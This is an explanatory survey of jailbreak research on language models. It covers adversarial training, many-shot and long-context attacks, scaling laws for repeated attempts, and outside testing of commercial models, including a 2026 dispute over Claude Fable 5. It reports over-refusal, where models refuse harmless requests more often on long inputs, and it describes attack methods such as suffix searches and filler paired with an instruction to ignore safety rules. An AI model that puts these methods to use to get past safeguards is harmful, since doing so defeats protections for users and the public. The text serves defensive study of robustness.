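Developers can create attacks for training by changing the numbers that represent tokens instead of searching for attack text. These attacks don't correspond to any text, yet training on them still protects against attacks made of real tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies why.

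They added a layer that represents tokens to the simple transformer from the earlier proof. The new bound on its error contains the factor

$$1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}$$

where $M$ is the number of examples the attacker alters and $\rho$ is the distance by which the attacker can shift each one. The bound therefore grows no faster than in proportion to the attack's length. Allowing larger changes inside the transformer during training makes the bound smaller.

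On Vicuna 7B, this kind of training took about 16 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 hours in the earlier experiment. Across six open models, the success rate of one automated suffix search fell from 11–85% to 3–24%. These rates are averages over five attempts. The earlier paper counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts worked, which gives higher rates.

Some models lost much of their usefulness. Mistral 7B's win rate against Davinci003 fell from 91% to 16%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell only from 91% to 77%. Fu and Wang proposed an extra penalty that keeps the token representations more balanced. It raised Vicuna's win rate from 37% to 65% but lowered a Llama 3 model's from 46% to 30%.

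Latent adversarial training, which Lin and colleagues tested with their search, makes changes deeper inside the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a typical version. A 16-step search, which can alter the model's internal values at four depths, looks for changes within a fixed limit that make a harmful answer more likely and a safe one less likely. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the model is more likely to give the safe answer despite these changes, and the process repeats.

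### Attacks of other kinds

Longer suffixes in training helped much less against an attack that involves no suffix. In this attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the harmful request. Fu and colleagues measured its success rate after training with suffixes of each length:

| Suffix length in training | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% |
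| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% |
| 30 tokens | 50% | 19% |
| 40 tokens | 44% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% |

Nearly all the improvement came from training on the shortest suffixes. The models probably learned to refuse somewhat more readily in general, and learned nothing more about rewritten requests from longer suffixes. An attack using a fixed role-play text was much easier to stop. Its success rate on Vicuna fell from 76% to 39% after training on 5-token suffixes and to zero after training on 20-token ones.

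*MixAT* (2025) compares several training methods on Zephyr 7B, another open model. The table gives the success rates of a suffix search and of persuasive rewording, then the share of requests on which at least one of a larger set of attacks succeeded. The last column is the score on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A low score means the model refuses too many of them.

| Training attacks | Suffix search | Persuasive rewording | At least one attack | Harmless requests |
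|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes | 0% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Rewordings | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Changes to token representations | 5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings combined with such changes | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| The same combination plus suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on suffixes alone stopped every suffix attack in this test but left most rewordings effective, and training on rewordings alone had the opposite result. A success rate for one kind of attack can make a model look far safer than it is. Training on a combination of attacks made models much more robust, although the most robust version also did poorly on the harmless requests. Adding suffixes to the combination meant training took about eight times as much compute.

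Latent adversarial training gave uneven results in the same comparison. With one version on Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Another version reduced this to 52.5%, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 23%, about what guessing would give. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate was 40% for a published model with this training, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

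Training against one attack can weaken protection against another. When Kim and colleagues translated their "purple" questions into French, models trained on English examples still avoided the French word "violet" at least 98% of the time. After adversarial training with English suffixes, that share fell to between 25% and 73%.

Two recent papers try to make training less dependent on particular attacks by increasing the variety of training attacks rather than their length. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that changes to a model's internal state aimed at a fixed harmful answer all produce much the same bad behaviour. Its method instead looks for changes that produce varied behaviour, and the paper reports that this improves resistance to jailbreaks. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any known attack strategy.

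### The number of attacks in training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) followed models through many rounds of adversarial training. It mostly studied classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. The attacker adds a suffix, usually ten tokens long, to make the model give the wrong answer. Success is easy to measure in this setup, which resembles an attack on a safety filter. But a chatbot that has to refuse harmful requests in any wording faces a harder task.

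In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing collection. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from this collection and some ordinary ones. After five rounds (1,000 attacks), the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

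Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and so fewer attack examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. Howe and colleagues don't establish why, but their other tests suggest that larger models learn rules that apply more widely beyond the training attacks. After training with attack text at the end of the prompt, larger models kept most of their protection when the text appeared 90% of the way through. Smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably kept its protection when the text came at the beginning, so moving the attack text could be enough to defeat the training.

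The quality of the training attacks mattered too. Training against a strong search protected models of all sizes against a weaker one. Training on random tokens gave much less protection against the strong search, reducing its success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and helping larger models even less.

A developer can also generate many training examples from one known attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied six attack strategies and assumed the developer had seen only a few successful examples of each. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, covering different harmful requests. The best method used these to train a safety filter that checks inputs and left the chat model unchanged.

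With one observed example of each strategy, this method reduced the average success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same type and by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen. It blocked few additional harmless requests. Generating more imitations helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

These results suggest that developers probably don't need a separate training example for every form of a known attack. Han and colleagues' results with 100 examples also support this. But Peng and colleagues chose the unseen variants in advance, so they didn't test what happens when an attacker studies the new filter and tries to get around it.

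More training data may only slow down such an attacker. In the "purple" experiment, a tenth of the training data was enough to make a model avoid the word on every ordinary question. Kim and colleagues found that training on more data made the suffix search harder, but the search still succeeded when they let it run longer.

### Computing power for attack and defence

The cost of attacking a model and the cost of defending it both matter if neither side can win outright. Howe and colleagues calculated how much computing power an attacker needs to keep a success rate of 2% as the developer spends more on adversarial training. On a graph where equal distances represent equal multiples, the results lie close to straight lines. A line with slope $b$ means that

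$$A\propto D^{\,b}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computing power and $D$ is the developer's. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double $A$ whenever the developer doubles $D$. All the measured slopes were below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a developer who used 16 times as much computing power would force the attacker to use only four times as much.

In this sense, attackers had the advantage at every model size in the study. But the advantage shrank as models grew, because larger models took more compute to attack for the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues. The study used a compute-intensive text search for both attack and training, and they note that more efficient training methods, such as those that change the model's internal values, might improve the developer's position.

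The slope compares how fast the developer's and the attackers' computation grow, not how much each uses. A developer trains a model once, whereas the attackers in these experiments had to search again for each input. But a single suffix can sometimes work on many inputs. In the "purple" experiment, finding one took an average of about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and it then worked on almost every test question.

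*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% chance of success. When the target grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, an automated suffix search needed about 20 times as much computation, rising from 24 trillion to 482 trillion operations. Another type of attack needed only 2.7 times as much. Running a model with 14 times as many parameters takes roughly 14 times as much computation, so most of the 20-fold increase probably comes from running the larger model. The second attack's increase was much smaller than 14-fold, so a larger model offers little protection against an attacker who can use methods that need little computation.

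Additional training also doesn't always increase the compute an attack needs. The same paper compares successive versions of one open model. An early version had learned by imitating good answers, and two attacks could not reach a 50% chance of success against it within the compute limit. Later training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers made the model less robust.

### One forbidden word

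The one-word definition in the "purple" experiment has no gaps, so every successful attack is a failure to enforce it. Kim and colleagues found such failures in adversarial training and in other defences.

The researchers tested three defences that acted on the prompt before or while the model processed it: rewording it, adding examples of refusals, and blocking improbable text. Across three models, seven of the nine combinations stopped nearly all the existing suffixes. But when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the share of answers without the word fell to 37.5% or less in all nine.

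An output filter solves the problem completely by checking each answer for the word. The same approach worked on a standard test of toxic language. The program that scores the test classified between 32% and 92% of the answers from five models as toxic. Using that program as a filter reduced the figure to zero without changing the models' scores on a reading test. This result is partly circular, because the filter and the test use the same definition of toxicity. Anything harmful that the program misses would still reach the user.

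A poor definition can also block useful answers. Kim and colleagues used a classifier from HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests, to filter a model's answers to ordinary reading questions. It rejected 64% of them, including a correct statement that Huguenot refugees first went to Switzerland and the Netherlands. Fu and colleagues used the same classifier to count successful attacks. It may be more accurate there, because it was built to judge answers to harmful requests, but any mistakes would still affect their success rates.

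## Experiments on long inputs and repeated attempts

An attacker who can't find a working suffix can still fill the rest of the context window or try again. In experiments since 2024, longer inputs made some models far easier to jailbreak, but made little difference to others and led some to refuse more often. Repeated attempts help more reliably, although test results can exaggerate their effect because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success.

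### Many demonstrations in one prompt

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied prompts that contain many demonstrations, invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Most of their tests used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Five demonstrations had no effect on it, but 256 worked consistently. On the most clearly harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens. In a separate test on five models, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make all of them give the harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

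To measure progress even when an attack almost never succeeds, they used the penalty $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability of a harmful answer. With $n$ demonstrations, the average penalty followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\ln P]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

If $K$ is zero, this is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. $C$ sets the height of the line, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and $\alpha$ sets its slope. The penalty approaches $K$ but never goes below it.

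The table uses invented numbers to show how each constant affects the probability of a harmful answer:

| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | 16 demonstrations | 256 demonstrations | 4,096 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7% | 29% | 73% |
| Higher intercept | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005% | 8% | 54% |
| Lower slope | 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% |
| Higher floor | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

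All three changes give the same protection against 16 demonstrations. The higher intercept helps little against 4,096, because it only quadruples the number of demonstrations the attacker needs. The higher floor keeps the probability below 0.7% at any length.

### Training against demonstrations

Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope. Anil and colleagues then trained models to respond harmlessly to the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten demonstrations, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again, the slope stayed about the same, and the floor did not change significantly, whether they used supervised examples or reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, concludes that this training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

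This looks less encouraging than Fu and colleagues' finding that training on short suffixes protects against longer ones, but the two groups measured different things. A higher intercept can also bring the success rate close to zero at every length a researcher tests, as it does for 16 demonstrations in the table. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited context window, but they doubt the protection would last, because an attacker can lower the intercept again by adding another kind of jailbreak. They also didn't train on prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, and doing so might have changed the slope.

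Reducing the slope could make a model less useful. Models also learn harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, and their performance on these tasks follows similar power laws. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer demonstrations. If the same mechanism is responsible for both the jailbreak and the learning of harmless tasks, a developer can't easily remove one without damaging the other.

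The power law describes the probability of particular harmful answers, and any one long answer is very improbable, so the law does not prove that a long enough prompt will succeed in practice. In some of the tests the penalty stayed above 100, meaning a probability below 10<sup>−43</sup>. A later study of Llama 3.1 8B found that the penalty fell steadily with more demonstrations, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, since Arora and colleagues fitted four different curves to similar data about equally well.

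Changing the prompt worked better than training. With 205 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. Adding warnings before and after the prompt reduced this to 2%, while adding examples of refusals at the start reduced it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* instead puts a single refusal at the end, but the prompts in its tests averaged only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens. The longest average, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, filled about half a per cent of that model's context window.

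### Demonstrations on newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested the attack on open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. They chose 50 harmful requests that models refused when asked plainly, and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The prompts began with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

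| Model | 256 demonstrations (about 64,000 tokens) | 512 demonstrations (about 128,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |

Gradual learning from demonstrations does not easily explain the sudden jumps for the first two models. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist this attack, which may explain the zeros for the 8B model, but the larger Llama 3.1 model failed to resist it on most requests at full length.

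In one comparison of several attacks, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for the version with many demonstrations. The researchers used 256 demonstrations on models that could fit them and 16 on the others. The attack might still succeed with longer inputs, but this result shows that it no longer works everywhere in its original form.

### Filler without harmful content

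Kim, Lee and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with harmless essays or with meaningless Latin-like text. In these tests, the prompt began with an instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules. The table gives the attack success rate at four prompt lengths:

| Model | Filler | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Essays | 3% | 91% | 47% | 15% |
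| Llama 3.1 70B | Meaningless text | 2% | 56% | 28% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Essays | 4% | 44% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meaningless text | 2% | 21% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Essays | 10% | 2% | 14% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Meaningless text | 11% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Essays | 4% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Meaningless text | 7% | 4% | 0% | 7% |

Harmless text can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. Repeating the same few harmless questions and answers had a similar effect, with a success rate of 85% on Llama 3.1 70B at full length. However, every filler test included the instruction to ignore safety rules, so the results show that filler can strengthen another jailbreak but not whether it can jailbreak a model by itself.

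Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor, which goes further than their data. Essays and meaningless text did not work equally well on Llama 3.1 70B at 131,072 tokens, and success with essays peaked at 8,192 tokens, so length alone can't explain the results. Their best evidence comes from varying the length of the harmful demonstrations. On the same model, 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium ones and 2,048 short ones each filled the window, and they succeeded on 88%, 85% and 80% of requests respectively. But 128 medium demonstrations succeeded only 4% of the time, while 128 short ones succeeded 68% of the time despite taking up much less room.

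Safety training may also affect which filler works. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful demonstrations and resisted harmless ones. Afterwards, it resisted harmful ones better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Training a model to watch for harmful examples would not necessarily protect it against harmless filler.

### Refusals at 100,000 tokens and more

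Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, often accumulate very long contexts. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful and harmless agent tasks and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other task descriptions. With random text after the task, the models changed in different ways:

- **GPT-5** refused nearly as often at every length as it did without padding, and its refusal rate was very high throughout.
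- **GPT-4.1 nano** refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- **Grok 4 Fast** refused about 80% without padding. At 200,000 tokens the rate had fallen to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to its main text.
- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less often at middle lengths and more often near the limit of its window.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often as inputs grew, but this did not mean more harm, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so the extra refusals did not make it safer in a useful sense. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its refusals. They suggest that models see mostly short sequences in training, so very long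 ones are unfamiliar. Padding before the task did less damage than padding after it, so position mattered as well as length.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar rise in refusals of harmless questions that contained a false assumption. Claude Haiku refused none of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, refused 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. A jailbreak test that counts every refusal as a successful defence could therefore make a model look safer on long inputs when it has mainly become less useful.

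### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attack has the same small probability $p$ of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, this gives an attacker about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and 99.3% in 5,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 attempts, a developer needs to reduce $p$ to about one in a million.

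The formula can be badly wrong when applied to a success rate averaged over different requests. Suppose an attack succeeds 0.2% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest. The average is again 0.1%, but no number of attempts can raise the overall success rate above 50%.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied how this variation affects success over many attempts. Let $P$ be the probability that an answer to a given request is safe, which varies from one request to another. If $\Pi_k$ is the average probability of at least one unsafe answer in $k$ attempts, then

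$$1-\Pi_k=\mathbb{E}[P^k]$$

They distinguish two patterns for large $k$:

$$1-\Pi_k\approx C k^{-\nu}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-\Pi_k\approx C k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

The first is polynomial and the second is exponential. The probability that all $k$ answers are safe, $1-\Pi_k$, shrinks exponentially. The attack success rate $\Pi_k$ approaches 1, so it can't keep growing exponentially.

The pattern depends on the safest requests. For example, if $P$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, some requests are almost perfectly safe, and $1-\Pi_k$ equals $1/(k+1)$, which is still 1% after 99 attempts. If $P$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, even the safest request gets an unsafe answer one time in ten, and $1-\Pi_k$ falls to about three in ten million after 99 attempts.

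Halder and colleagues found that several small open models followed the polynomial pattern without an attack, but could switch to the exponential one when an automated search added attack text to the prompt. A stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo 4.5, stayed close to the polynomial pattern even under attack. They also reproduced both patterns in a mathematical model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the attack text shifts probability towards unsafe answers.

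### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers another explanation for the exponential pattern. Biroli studied attacks that make many random changes to a request and try each version. The theory compares a model to a particle in a trap, which occasionally gets enough energy to escape. The probability that version $a$ of request $b$ gets an unsafe answer is

$$p_{b,a}=e^{-\alpha_b-\eta_{b,a}/T}$$

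as long as this is at most 1. Here $\alpha_b$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, $\eta_{b,a}$ is an extra barrier that varies randomly between versions, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. If the barriers are 2 and 3, the probability is 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 1.8% at 1.5. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary for a given model and type of random change.

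Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Safety and instruction training made a large difference, cutting the estimated success rate per attempt for a typical request to Qwen2.5 7B from about 49% to 1.2%. Biroli then tried each of 400 harmful requests up to 10,000 times on two of the trained models. The five numbers for each model came from a separate test, with 300 answers to each of 100 versions of every request. Biroli used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after more than 100 attempts. These predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for an earlier statistical model.

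The results did not follow a power law with a fixed exponent. On Qwen2.5 7B, doubling the number of attempts reduced the share of requests for which every attempt had failed by about 20% at 30 attempts and 46% at 3,000. Extrapolating a fixed power law from a small test would therefore underestimate the success of an attacker who can make many attempts.

According to Biroli, the decline becomes exponential because a test set contains a limited number of requests. Suppose a set has two requests, with jailbreak success rates of 1% and 0.1% per attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the first has almost certainly succeeded at least once, while the second still has a 37% chance of never having succeeded. The average chance that every attempt has failed then depends almost entirely on the second request, so it declines exponentially. The same happens in any finite set once only the hardest request contributes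 much to the average. When Biroli used smaller random subsets of the 400 requests, the decline became exponential earlier.

This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. They used attack text from automated searches, which Biroli's theory does not cover. Stronger attack text could make even the hardest requests easier to jailbreak, and this would also produce an earlier switch in a finite test set. Much larger test sets would help distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters less to someone who wants an answer to one particular request, because if each attempt independently has the same chance of success, the probability of failing every time declines exponentially from the start.

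### When the judge is wrong

The main judge in Biroli's experiment was Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier. In a blind check of 500 answers from Qwen2.5 3B, only 14% of the answers Granite Guardian had flagged as jailbreaks were harmful, after weighting for how often each type of answer occurred. The figure was 79% for the stricter HarmBench classifier and 88% for answers that both classifiers had flagged.

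Such errors add up over repeated attempts. On the 20 hardest requests, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a 76% chance of appearing jailbroken within 100 attempts. With Granite Guardian as the judge, all 400 requests eventually seemed to succeed, and the exponential decline began after about 100 attempts. When Biroli required both judges to agree, 39 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts.

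The audit does not show that the attack was weaker overall. Three of the 96 answers that both judges had passed were also harmful. The two judges passed about 3.8 million answers, so if even 1% were harmful, the judges missed more harmful answers than they correctly flagged. The sample is too small to reliably estimate how many they missed. Biroli also limited answers to 96 tokens and counted partial or poor-quality harmful content, so the audit doesn't measure how useful a complete answer would be to an attacker.

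### Why real attempts are related

Attempts on the same request are often not independent. Suppose one in ten versions of a request gets a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But ten attempts with one randomly chosen version have only about a 10% chance of any success, because nine in ten versions never work. In Biroli's theory, too, repeated attempts with one version are never more likely to succeed than the same number of attempts with separate random versions.

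Developers can also respond to failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before losing the account, even with unlimited attempts. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 60%, unless the developer notices that the same attacker controls them. Filling a million-token window on every attempt would also make the attack slower, more expensive and easier to notice. None of this protects a model with downloadable weights, because an attacker can run it privately and try as often as their computing power allows.

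## Evidence from deployed models and outside testing

A company that runs its own model can add safety filters, watch for suspicious users and fix weaknesses as people report them. The experiments on small open models left out most of these protections. Testers have still found ways past the safeguards of leading commercial models, although the best-defended ones now take far more work to break. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic clashed over how much protection a developer can reasonably promise.

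### Universal jailbreaks and expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests to the same model. These are more dangerous than a jailbreak that gets a single harmful answer, because someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

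The effort needed to jailbreak a system varied widely. AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. This probably overstates how much harder it became to discover a jailbreak, because the testers used an attack that was already public on the first system and had to invent a new one for the second. Still, blocking public attacks stops people who can only copy existing attacks, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

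In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's tests, Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times as easy to jailbreak as closed ones. AISI thinks the differences come mostly from how much each company has invested in its defences. It adds that a subject with few legitimate uses may be easier to protect, since a filter can block more of it without hindering ordinary users.

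In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one become a poorer measure of security, and the computing power and number of attempts needed matter more. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

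This unbroken record is strong evidence about the systems AISI tested. It doesn't prove that every future system will have a universal jailbreak, because a future system might use a defence that nobody has built yet.

### Safety filters on Fable 5

AISI notes that the progress on biological misuse followed new layers of defence, including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are safety filters that monitor conversations as they happen. Davies says his team still found a number of attacks on these filters and worked with Anthropic on fixes, as it did with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

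Anthropic extended its filters for Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed, and Anthropic gives it only to selected organisations. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

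In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn a reward for breaking the filters, without finding a universal jailbreak. One testing partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

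A thousand hours of testing without success is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists. If testers like these found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every 333 hours, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. At that rate, a team of ten people working 40 hours a week would find one in less than a week on average. More skilled attackers might be faster, as AISI's early progress suggests.

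Anthropic deliberately made the filters strict. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but we can't treat this as the false alarm rate, because some of those sessions may have involved real misuse. The rate also varies widely between users. A programmer might rarely notice the filters, while a biologist would get the older model's answers to most questions about biology.

### What a jailbreak costs

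Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of their own earlier models, which makes it hard to compare companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, and a program recombined these into several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, then estimated how much an attacker using the same program would have to spend to find one.

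| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks, $58 for an attack that worked in every area tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The figures for the last two models are lower limits for this program. FAR.AI says that skilled attackers who build on what works would probably find many more jailbreaks, and that for some models such expertise increased the number about tenfold. There may also be a cheaper attack that the program can't build.

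Even $14,000 would not deter a criminal who expected to steal millions. The cost per user also falls when people share a jailbreak, to $14 each if a thousand people use one that cost $14,000 to find. To stop this, the developer has to notice the attack and block it before it spreads.

FAR.AI calls the gap fixable because the weaknesses it found belong to known types of attack, and other companies already run defences against them. This is a good argument that Grok and Gemini could be made much harder to break. It doesn't show that any company could prevent every jailbreak, and FAR.AI says that failing to find a jailbreak does not certify a model as secure.

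An attacker refused by one model can also try another. FAR.AI therefore argues that security depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models, however good the filters on the others are.

### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5's public release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak that gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models, not only Anthropic's.

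On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the order also applied to its own foreign employees, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

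Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow and the response disproportionate. The demonstration Anthropic had seen identified a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic suspected that no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no leading company could release new models.

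Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company's first statement did not mention this code. Anthropic gave the same task to at least eight other models, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write equivalent code.

The government's reasoning is harder to establish because it did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an unnamed official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

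Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour an executive order from earlier that month on testing advanced models before release. But the order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned launch and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

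CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives a better argument for the government's side. Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities would soon follow. If they were right, it mattered little that the first outputs were harmless, because those outputs showed that the filters around an exceptionally capable hacking tool had gaps. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, but it can't show what the next one would do. But AISI has found gaps in every system it has tested, so a government can't use the existence of a gap to decide which models to withdraw.

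The conflict had other sources besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic's source said it quickly withdrew access when the government asked.

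By June 18, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Many AI security experts answered that all current models can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix. More than a hundred technology and security executives had already asked the government to lift the ban. Their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), argued that the ban took the best models away from people who use them to find and fix software flaws.

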